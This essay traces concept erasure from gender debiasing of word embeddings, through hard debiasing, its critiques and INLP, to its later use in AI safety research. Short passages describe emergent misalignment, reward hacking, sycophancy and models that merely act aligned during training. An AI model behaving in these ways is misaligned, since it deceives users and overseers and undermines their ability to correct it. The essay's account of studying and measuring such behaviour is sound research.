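# Concept erasure from word-embedding debiasing to AI safety, and what its late uptake says about two research communities

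## Word vectors, concept directions and the two research communities

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for editing the numbers inside a machine-learning model so that a classifier can no longer recover a chosen concept, such as gender, from them. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used an early version to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. At the time, developers were building word vectors into software for tasks such as web search and CV parsing.

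From about 2023, researchers studying AI systems that pursue unintended goals visibly took up the same mathematics. They use erasure to find out what drives such behaviour in a language model and sometimes to prevent it. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey commissioned by governments, cited an erasure paper. The basic linear algebra had been public since 2016 and is no harder than a first-year university course, so it is odd that the second use came about seven years after the first. One possible explanation is that the two groups read different papers and go to different conferences. Another is that the models and behaviours that interest the second group did not exist in 2016.

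### How words become vectors

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, its vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method now known as word2vec, which learns these vectors from a large body of text. In one version, a small model takes each word in the text and predicts the words up to ten places on either side, with less weight on the distant ones. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions, so words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) traces the idea behind the method to the linguist J. R. Firth, who in 1957 defined a word's meaning by "the company it keeps". The embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues edited was trained on Google News articles and covers 3 million words and phrases,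 with 300 numbers for each.

To compare two vectors, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. This is the inner product, u·v. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they stand at right angles and negative when they point apart. Because long vectors inflate it, researchers often divide by the two lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

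cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine runs from −1 to 1. For vectors of length 1 it equals the inner product.

Subtracting word vectors is also meaningful. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word to the result is "queen". In other words, man − woman is roughly the same vector as king − queen.

*On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) sets out the usual statistical explanation. Take a context word such as "food". It is about as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman", and about as likely near "king" as near "queen", so both ratios are close to 1. For "dress" or "he" both ratios move away from 1, and by a similar factor. For most context words c, then,

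p(c | man) / p(c | woman) ≈ p(c | king) / p(c | queen)

Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences. If each word's vector were a list of log-probabilities, one for every context word, man − woman would match king − queen entry by entry.

Real embeddings squeeze that enormous list into a few hundred numbers, and it is less obvious why the pattern survives. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes (feminine or not, royal or not) and assume that each attribute influences a word's surroundings independently of the others. Many embeddings approximate the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Under this assumption, that logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute, and switching one attribute moves a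 word's vector by the same amount whatever its other attributes are. The model also explains the odd finding that the analogy still works after researchers remove from the data the co-occurrences of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and every similar pair. The gender difference is spread across the whole vocabulary, so deleting a few telling sentences from the training text would not remove it.

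The famous analogies make the method look somewhat better than it is. The standard search excludes the words in the question, so "man is to king as woman is to what?" can never return "king". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) removed that restriction, and accuracy on the usual test set fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The search most often returned the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The shift from "man" to "woman" is real, but often too small to move a word all the way to its counterpart.

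### Directions, projection and probes

If the vector differences man − woman, king − queen and he − she all point in roughly the same direction, that shared direction is a concept direction, in this case for gender. Single pairs are noisy ("man" is also a verb, as in "man the station"), so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs into one direction g of length 1. The inner product v·g measures how far a word's vector v extends along g.

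Modern language models compute a new vector for each piece of text at every layer, rather than using only one fixed vector per word. Researchers call these vectors representations or activations, and can find directions in them in almost the same way as in word vectors. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a "misalignment direction" for models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It uses 50 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. It averages the activations over each answer, subtracts the aligned average from the misaligned one, averages the 50 differences and scales the result to length 1. The paper warns that the direction may also pick up differences in content or style. A gender direction built from word pairs has the same weakness.

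Once there is a direction, projection removes it. For a direction g of length 1, the edited vector is

v′ = v − (v·g)g

Suppose vectors had only two entries, with g = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2, 1). Then v·g = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and v′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A second word, u = (0.2, −1.4), has u·g = −1, so u′ = (0.2, −1.4) + (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The two words differed only along g, so the edit gives them the same vector, and no later calculation on the edited vectors can tell them apart.

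Words in a real embedding differ in many ways besides gender, and projection preserves those differences. That is useful, but projection can also leave traces of gender along other directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) reports dozens to hundreds of such directions in the word vectors it examined.

To check whether an edit has worked, researchers train a classifier on the edited vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and assigns x to one of two classes by the sign of the total, w·x + b. The boundary between the classes is flat. Researchers call a classifier a probe when they train it to find out what a model's representations contain. In the procedure that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, researchers leave the original model unchanged, collect its representations at some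 layer, and train a separate classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether a word is a noun.

Probes are often linear, partly because a more flexible probe may learn the task on its own. Belinkov reports a test in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomised labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them. The gap between scores on real and random labels tended to be wide for linear probes and narrow for nonlinear ones, so a nonlinear probe's high score may come more from the probe than from the model under study.

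### Present, readable, used

*LEACE* (2023), which derived an exact formula for linear erasure, says that concept erasure aims to remove specified features from a representation, and gives two reasons for doing so. One is fairness, for example stopping a classifier from using gender or race. The other is interpretability, because researchers can remove a concept and see how the model's behaviour changes to learn how the model used it. Most of the methods aim for linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess.

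The claim that the model no longer "has" the concept goes much further than that result. A model can "have" a concept in three separate senses. The concept may be present in the representation, meaning that the vectors carry some information about it in some form. A linear classifier may be able to read it. And the model may use it, meaning that later steps in the computation depend on it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how neuroscience, philosophy and computer science talk about representation, makes nearly the same division.

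A representation can contain a concept in a form that is hard to read. Baker and colleagues give the example of the signals leaving the retina, which contain the information that a viewer is looking at a cat, but which the brain has to process much further before a linear decoder could find it. In a simpler example, the "yes" cases are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the "no" cases are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The sign of the product of the two coordinates always gives the answer, but no straight line separates the groups, and the best one misclassifies a quarter of the points.

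This is why researchers disagree about which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues, in work that Belinkov reviews, argue for the most powerful probe available because it best estimates how much information the vectors contain. Such a probe is the right tool for determining whether a concept is present, but a poor measure of how easily the rest of the network could extract it.

Probes can also recover a concept that has little effect on a model's output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on strings of nested brackets in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the directions they found barely changed accuracy on widely separated pairs. Blocking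 the connection that carries information from an opening bracket to its partner cut that accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a randomly chosen connection.

Further experiments in the same work indicate that the network does use the decodable directions when it computes where to look for the matching bracket, so the example is less clear-cut than those figures suggest. "Not used" here means that removing the directions at one point did no harm. The networks also had only two layers, and nobody has shown that the result holds in a model of commercial size.

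Evidence that a model uses information therefore has to come from intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Erasure is one way to do that, so a technique for reducing bias could also be used to study models.

*LEACE* acknowledges that "use" is a vague word, but argues that a model uses a concept only if its outputs carry information about it. If the information is gone from a vector, nothing computed from that vector alone can bring it back. Linear erasure, however, guarantees only that linear classifiers will fail to recover the concept. That is enough when only a single linear layer follows, as at the end of many classification networks. In a deep network, later nonlinear steps could in principle recover what a linear probe misses.

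### Fairness research, alignment research and the people in between

Fairness research studies bias and discrimination in machine learning and aims to keep automated systems from treating people worse because of a protected attribute such as race or gender. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, place this work within a wider literature they call AI ethics. The most frequent topic they find there is bias in automated decisions, followed by the lack of suitable fairness measures. Biased representations, the problem that erasure addresses most directly, also rank high. The field's two main venues are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both founded in 2018.

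Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, especially as the systems grow more capable. Their work is part of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call AI safety. Typical problems include reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure, and sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Some researchers study models that merely act aligned during training. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety. Researchers often publish new results as preprints or posts on blogs such as LessWrong, and much of the work comes from company laboratories and independent institutes.

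Many of the people who built erasure methods fit neither description well. Bolukbasi and colleagues, at Boston University and Microsoft Research, had a fairness motive, but they published two years before FAccT and AIES existed. Ravfogel and colleagues worked mostly at Bar-Ilan University and the Allen Institute for AI, and presented their method at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the leading conference on language processing. Their paper tests the method on bias, but its first examples of information one might want to remove are verb tense and part of speech. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), several of the same people then erased grammatical categories to see whether a language model relied on them, an experiment unrelated to fairness.

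*LEACE* also has authors from Bar-Ilan, along with others from ETH Zürich, Booz Allen Hamilton and EleutherAI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count EleutherAI, an open research group, among safety organisations.

An affiliation does not show how someone would describe their own field, and some of these researchers may have identified with more than one. Still, the list suggests a more complicated history than a tool passing from fairness to alignment, because much of the technique came from language processing, which both groups drew on. If alignment researchers were slow to notice it, their limited contact with computational linguistics may have mattered as much as their limited contact with fairness research.

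## Removing the gender direction from word embeddings (2016)

The historian Ben Schmidt removed gender from a set of word vectors in *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015), about nine months before Bolukbasi and colleagues released their paper. He had trained word2vec on roughly 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors and wanted to see how the words would relate to one another if no pattern followed gender. He projected the difference he − she out of every word's vector, then the difference man − woman. This moved "guy" from the 1,826th closest word to "she" to about the sixth. "He" became the closest, because the edit had given "he" and "she" the same vector.

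After removing the gender direction, Schmidt could look for pairs of words that students use in much the same way, except that one is associated with men and the other with women, such as "genius" and "goddess" or "surgeon" and "nurse". He mentioned in passing that someone might use the same idea to build a bias detector, but he was studying how students write about their teachers.

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe Schmidt's work as independent of theirs and simpler. He removed gender from everything, whereas they wanted to keep it in words that are female by definition, such as "queen" and "sister", because language software needs that information. They wanted to remove it from words such as "nurse" and "receptionist", where the association can do harm. Their example is a search for computer science PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory held 127 student pages that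 differed only in the names. The embedding places computing terms closer to male names than to female ones, so a search engine that relied on it could rank John's page above Mary's. The example was hypothetical, but other researchers had already found that word vectors could improve search results.

### Ten pairs, one direction

The team started with the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News embedding and dropped any that had 20 or more characters or contained capital letters, digits or punctuation. They scaled the vectors of the remaining 26,377 words and phrases to length 1.

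They then chose ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. To check the pairs against ordinary usage, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to suggest words that have a gender by definition (such as "waitress") and words that have one by stereotype (such as "sewing"). They kept the 100 most frequent suggestions from each list and sorted each word by whether its vector lay closer to "she" or to "he". The sorting matched the workers' judgments for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. Of the ten pairs, Mary–John matched least often on the definitional words, at 75%.

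To combine the ten difference vectors d₁ to d₁₀ into one gender direction, the team took their first principal component, the single direction that fits all ten best. It is the vector g of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

(d₁·g)² + (d₂·g)² + … + (d₁₀·g)²

One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than the best direction does for ten random vectors. The team took this as a sign that g captures gender. Their method also works with several directions, but they used only this one and left the rest of the variation in place.

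### Direct and indirect bias

Direct bias is an association between the gender direction and a word that ought to be neutral. For a set N of neutral words, Bolukbasi and colleagues define it as

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over every word w in N

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the measure is the average absolute value of the cosine. With c = 0, even a slight overlap with g counts in full, which might suit a setting such as college admissions.

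For 327 occupations and c = 1, the result was 0.08, a modest average given that two random directions in 300 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.05 in absolute value. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". The occupations' positions along this axis correlated (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is. They also correlated (0.81) with the positions in a second embedding, which other researchers had trained on web pages using a different method, GloVe.

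"Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers often leave out what readers will assume. Counting these phrases would therefore wrongly link nursing to men. A word's vector can still reflect the association with women, because it depends on all the contexts in which the word appears.

The vectors can also exaggerate a gender association found in the training text. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) measured the strength of gender associations in Wikipedia text and in a word2vec embedding trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average was nearly the same, at 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450, and "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female. The likely reason is that "nurse"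 and "woman" occur in similar contexts, which can make their vectors similar even if the two words seldom appear together.

The same process links neutral words to one another, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because text associates both "receptionist" and "softball" with women. To measure this, they split each word vector into a part along g and a remainder, w = (w·g)g + w⊥, and compare the similarity of two words before and after removing the gender part:

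β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w·v)

β is the share of the similarity between two word vectors that disappears when one removes g from both and rescales them to length 1. It was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", 20% for "bookkeeper" and "softball", and −1% for "pitcher" and "softball". The last value is close to zero, as one would hope, since pitchers play softball.

An invented example with three numbers per word shows how an association can outlast the edit. Let g = (1, 0, 0), receptionist = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and softball = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). All three vectors have length 1, and both words have a gender component of 0.6. Their similarity is

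0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.64 + 0 × 0.48 = 0.872

Removing g sets the first entry to zero. The remainders, (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.64, 0.48), both have length 0.8, so rescaling them to unit length gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their similarity falls from 0.872 to 0.80, so β is 0.072 / 0.872, or about 8%. Neither word has any direct bias left, but they are almost as similar as before. The real pair's similarity fell much further, though a third of it remained.

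β is a limited test of the edit because it attributes to gender only the similarity that comes from the words' components along g. Once two words have no component along g, β is zero for them by definition, even if other gender information in their vectors still makes them similar.

### Neutralise, equalise, soften

Hard debiasing has two steps after finding g. The first, neutralise, applies to every word that the researchers class as gender-neutral. It projects out g and restores the vector to length 1:

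w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

On its own this step does not treat men and women alike, because pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ in ways that have nothing to do with g. In the original embedding, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by a wider margin than for other gender pairs. The second step, equalise, deals with this. For a pair a and b, with a further along g, take the average μ = (a + b)/2 and remove its gender component to get ν = μ − (μ·g)g. Then set

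a′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

b′ = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The two words now differ only in gender and lie at equal distances on either side of neutral. Suppose grandmother = (0, 1, 0), grandfather = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and babysit, already neutralised, = (0, 0.6, 0.8), with g = (1, 0, 0) as before. "Babysit" has a similarity of 0.60 to "grandmother" and 0.36 to "grandfather". The average of the pair is (−0.4, 0.8, 0), so ν = (0, 0.8, 0) and the new gender components have size √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. The new vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and "babysit" has a similarity of 0.48 to both. After both steps, every neutral word is exactly as close to one member of an equalised pair as to the other.

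Equalising has a cost. One can "grandfather" a regulation, meaning exempt existing cases from it, but nobody "grandmothers" one, and the edit erases that distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a soft version, which looks for a single matrix T to apply to every vector. With all the word vectors as the columns of a matrix W and the neutral ones as the columns of N, T minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

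where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. The first term is a penalty for changing the similarity of any two words. The second is a penalty for any gender component that remains in the neutral words. The number λ sets the balance between them, and as it grows the result approaches the neutralise step. The team used λ = 0.2.

The method depends on knowing which words are gender-neutral. Gender-specific words are fewer, so the team listed those instead. They used dictionary definitions to select 218 gender-specific words, trained a linear classifier on that list, and ran it on all 3 million entries in the full embedding. This produced 6,449 gender-specific words, and hard debiasing neutralises all the others.

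Some people doubted that anyone should make such edits. Schmidt's *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016) contrasts the paper with a draft by researchers at Princeton and Bath, who held that bias and meaning are so entangled that debiasing necessarily harms meaning. Schmidt thought a job-recommendation engine should obviously be debiased, and that telling engineers to consult ethicists first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues conceded that the associations might sometimes be useful statistics, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality. Schmidt called their algorithm better than his own, but noted that it assumes anyone who can name a prejudice can remove it with linear algebra.

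### The evidence from analogies

To test the edit, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched for pairs of words that complete "she is to x as he is to y". They scored each pair by the cosine between she − he and x − y, and excluded pairs more than a distance of 1 apart so that x and y would be related in meaning. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. In the original embedding, at least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. After hard debiasing, this fell to 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs, such as queen–king, stayed about the same. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

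The vectors also remained useful. On two standard tests of whether related words have similar vectors, scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. The score on a test of ordinary analogies stayed at 57.0.

The fall from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method nearly guarantees it. If x and y are both neutralised words, neither has a component along g, so x − y has none either. After equalising, she − he lies entirely along g. The cosine between the two differences is therefore zero, so the pair cannot rank among the best. Any stereotyped pair that survives should contain a word that the procedure exempted as gender-specific. The analogy test thus measured the choice of exemptions more than the removal of gender information.

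Ethayarajh and colleagues found problems with that list, which included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but omitted "godfather". They also tested whether known analogies still held after the edit. Among strongly gendered analogies, hard debiasing with the 2016 list preserved 80.0% of the stereotyped ones and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, roughly the reverse of the aim. They then kept the projection and changed only how they chose the words to edit. They built one direction from definitional pairs such as man − woman and another from stereotyped pairs such as doctor − midwife, and edited a word only if it lay further along the stereotyped direction. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones.

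Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies as evidence of bias. The code of Bolukbasi and colleagues excludes the words in the question, so it cannot answer "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" with "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction from the standard search, it returned "doctor", and it completed the analogy in the 2016 paper's title with "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". The title analogy did not come from the paper's own formula, because "computer programmer" is not among the 50,000 most frequent entries.

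The formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for their 150 pairs leaves less room for leading questions, because the researcher supplies only "she" and "he", but its results still depend on its settings. When the analogy is "man is to doctor as woman is to", the original settings give "midwife". Cutting the vocabulary from 50,000 words to 25,000 gives "nurse", doubling it to 100,000 gives "gynecologist", and lowering δ to 0.8 gives "doctors". "Gynecologist" is ambiguous, because it may reflect the patients' sex rather than the doctor's.

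Researchers can also find what they expect to find. Nissim and colleagues describe a later paper on racial bias in which the queries were accidentally run backwards. The paper reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", when the actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Despite such problems, Nissim and colleagues still accepted that embeddings encode human biases, but they thought the subject needed better tests.

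### Recovering gender after the edit

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, ran several such tests to see whether the hard-debiased vectors could still be used to work out which words had leaned male or female. They agreed that the 2016 method removes the gender direction perfectly from the words it edits. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, which left 26,189 words, and labelled each by its position along he − she in the original embedding.

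The simplest experiment used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into groups around central points without using labels, to split the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups. The groups matched the original gender labels for 99.9% of the words before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. K-means with two groups draws a flat boundary halfway between the two centres, so a linear classifier could also separate the debiased words with at least 92.5% accuracy, which means hard debiasing had failed to achieve linear guardedness.

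They then took the 5,000 most biased words, half leaning male and half female, and trained a classifier with a curved boundary on 1,000 of them. After debiasing, it predicted the original leaning of the other 4,000 with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before debiasing and 50% for guessing.

This is because projection leaves most similarities between neutral words nearly unchanged, as in the invented example above, so words that clustered together because of gender mostly still do. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg correlated the number of a word's nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male with the word's own original bias. The correlation fell only from 0.741 to 0.686, and for professions from 0.747 to 0.606.

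It is debatable how much of this is bias. The most extreme words in the experiment included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "burly" and "training_camp" on the other, so grouping the words by subject would also partly group them by gender. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly argue that the neighbour measure may count "chemist" as male simply because it is close to other scientific words. But this distinction may not help a job applicant screened by a classifier. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a program trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to favour men from such cues without using the word "he".

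They also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words are to two other sets. Male and female names still differed significantly in their closeness to career and family words, to mathematics and arts words and, more narrowly (p = 0.047), to science and arts words. This result deserves less weight than the clustering and classification experiments, which do not depend on WEAT. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can show an association where none exists, for instance when one set of words is more common than the other. Using one word per set, they could make "door" significantly more male than "curtain" by comparing both with "masculine" and "feminine", and significantly more female by comparing them with "woman" and "man".

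Gonen and Goldberg ran the same experiments on a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues and found the same weakness, even though this method trains new vectors instead of editing existing ones. It concentrates gender information in the last number of each vector, then discards that number. K-means still recovered gender for 85.6% of the words, and the classifier for 96.53%. Both methods define bias as a word's position along a gender direction, but Gonen and Goldberg argue that this position is an indicator of bias rather than the whole of it.

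### A less fair classifier

Bolukbasi, by then at Google, helped to test hard debiasing in a working classifier. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained neural networks to predict a person's occupation from a short online biography, using 397,340 biographies and 28 occupations. Their main measure was the true positive rate (TPR) gap, the difference between the shares of men and women in an occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly. If it identified 80% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons would be 0.10. They averaged the gap over all occupations.

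They also trained a probe to predict the subject's gender from each network's last internal layer. The networks differed only in their input: the original GloVe vectors, the original vectors with explicitly gendered words deleted from the biographies, hard-debiased vectors, and "strongly debiased" vectors. To make the strongly debiased vectors, they neutralised every word in the vocabulary, including "he" and "she", and equalised the pairs.

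| Input | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| Gendered words deleted | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Strong debiasing | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |

Hard debiasing made the classifier less fair. Prost and colleagues traced the problem to the explicitly gendered words, which the method leaves unchanged. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original embedding their small gender components vary considerably and largely mask the signal from words such as "she" and "his". Hard debiasing sets those components to zero, so the network can detect the person's gender from the gendered words more easily.

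Strong debiasing closes that channel, because both words in an equalised pair get the same vector. It reduced the gap slightly more than deleting the words did, and lowered accuracy much less. Its first step, projection, resembles Schmidt's 2015 removal of gender from the whole vocabulary. Projection alone gave a gap of 0.103, which was worse than with the original vectors, while equalising alone gave 0.080. Prost and colleagues suggest that projection by itself leaves too much of the difference between explicitly gendered words such as "he" and "she".

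The right edit therefore depends on what the vectors are used for. Someone solving analogies wants "queen" to stay female, but someone sorting job applicants may prefer software that cannot tell "he" from "she".

### When projection is enough

Ethayarajh and colleagues defended projection by proving that, under certain conditions, it gives the same result as training on text without the bias. Word2vec implicitly works from a table M, whose entry M(w, x) is the logarithm of how often the words w and x occur together relative to chance. Training gives each word x a word vector and a context vector, written x_c, so that w·x_c approximates M(w, x). Ethayarajh and colleagues call w unbiased with respect to a pair of words (x, y), such as "man" and "woman", if w is equally associated with both, meaning that M(w, x) = M(w, y).

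Now suppose that the vectors reproduce M exactly and that every context vector is the same multiple λ of the corresponding word vector. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in soft debiasing.) Then

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w·x_c − w·y_c = λ w·(x − y)

If projection has removed the direction x − y from w, the right-hand side is zero, so w is unbiased with respect to the pair. The same holds for any number of pairs at once if the projection removes every pair's difference vector.

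Hard debiasing violated two of the conditions. It removed only the single best-fitting direction, although ten differences can span up to ten dimensions. It also scaled all the vectors to length 1 beforehand, so M cannot in general be rebuilt from them. Even without this scaling, real embeddings reproduce M only approximately.

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. Removing man − woman makes a word neutral between "man" and "woman", but not necessarily between "policeman" and "policewoman", because the two differences need not be parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender. The theorem also doesn't constrain how "nurse" relates to "receptionist", and the neighbour experiment detected relationships of this kind.

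Ravfogel and colleagues took the theorem to mean that projection works if one removes all the relevant directions. The ten pairs from 2016 supply far too few of them. When Ravfogel and colleagues projected all ten difference vectors out of a set of GloVe vectors, a linear classifier could still identify the gender leaning of words with 80.7% accuracy. Their method therefore learns the directions from data instead of relying on pairs that people think of.

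## Iterative nullspace projection (2020)

Ravfogel and colleagues call their method iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier to predict a concept such as gender, projects out the direction that the classifier used, and trains another classifier on the edited vectors. It repeats these steps until a linear classifier can do no better than guess. The projection is the same operation as in hard debiasing, but the directions come from trained classifiers, an idea the team took from adversarial training.

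### Learning what to remove

Adversarial training of this kind owes much to work on images. Labelled synthetic images are cheap to make, but a network trained on them often does badly on real photographs. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted their network to rely only on features that look the same in both. They attached a second classifier, the adversary, which tried to tell from the network's internal representation whether an image came from the synthetic set or the real one. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its own error, L_adv. It adjusts the layers that produce the representation to reduce

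L_task − λ L_adv

where L_task is the error on the main task. The minus sign rewards these layers for confusing the adversary, and λ sets how much that counts.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, name this line of work as their inspiration. They replaced the synthetic-or-real label with a sensitive one and applied the method to fairness, for example predicting income in a way that does not depend on gender. They also applied it to privacy, which they tested by removing surnames from pictures of faces. They trace the adversarial idea to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wanted the parts of a representation to be independent of one another.

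Privacy remained a separate motive. A phone might turn an email into a vector and send only the vector to a spam filter in the cloud. In *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018), Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen trained representations to make it harder for an eavesdropper to recover the writer's age or gender, or the people named in the text.

Adversarial training can look more successful than it is. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, as inferred from location and dialect. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same representations, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used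 in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. Without adversarial training the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested.

Elazar and Goldberg later wrote the INLP paper with three coauthors and kept some of their earlier vocabulary. They had called an attribute "guarded" if no classifier could predict it from the representation better than chance, and "leaked" otherwise. They had also shown why a method needs testing with new classifiers, and INLP includes that test by training a new classifier in every round. Another drawback of adversarial training is that it needs a main task to train on, which a table of word vectors doesn't have.

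Projection had also been used outside fairness research. Software that verifies a speaker's identity has to cope with differences between recordings of the same person. Kajarekar and Stolcke (2007), in *NAP and WCCN*, compared two techniques for this, including nuisance attribute projection. Karam and Campbell (2009), in *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification*, describe that technique as removing undesirable variability. A privacy paper with a name closer to INLP's, *Cleaning the Null Space* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2017), deleted the parts of the input that a predictor doesn't use, so that nobody could infer confidential facts from them. INLP does nearly the reverse by deleting what a classifier for the protected attribute uses.

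Fairness research was therefore only one source of erasure. It supplied the best-known projection method and the problem on which the INLP team tested its own method, but learned removal also came from computer vision and privacy research.

### Train, project, repeat

Suppose the concept has two values, and the linear classifier scores a vector x by w·x + b. The nullspace of w is the set of all vectors for which w·x = 0. In a plane it is a line, and in 300 dimensions it is a flat space of 299 dimensions at right angles to w. If w has length 1, projecting x onto the nullspace gives

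Px = x − (w·x)w, where P = I − wwᵀ

This is the 2016 formula with the classifier's weights in place of the gender direction g. Afterwards the classifier gives every vector the same score, b, so it has become useless. INLP runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier w₁ to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of w₁.
3. Train a new classifier w₂ on the projected vectors and project them onto its nullspace.
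4. Continue until a new classifier cannot beat a constant guess, then combine all the projections into one matrix P.

If the concept has more than two values, the classifier has a row of weights for each value, and each round removes all the directions the rows span.

The goal is linear guardedness, which Ravfogel and colleagues define in terms of accuracy. They describe stopping when no further classifier can be trained, but the printed algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input, and their experiments used preset numbers between 35 and 300. Users of INLP therefore have to check on fresh data whether the vectors are guarded. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that the edit may fail on data that differ from the training data.

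The directions from different rounds are orthogonal when training starts with all weights at zero and each step adds a multiple of an input vector, as is common. After the first round, every input lies in the nullspace of w₁, so w₂ does too. The projections can therefore be applied in any order, and their product is itself a projection onto the intersection of the classifiers' nullspaces. When the concept has two values, each round removes one dimension.

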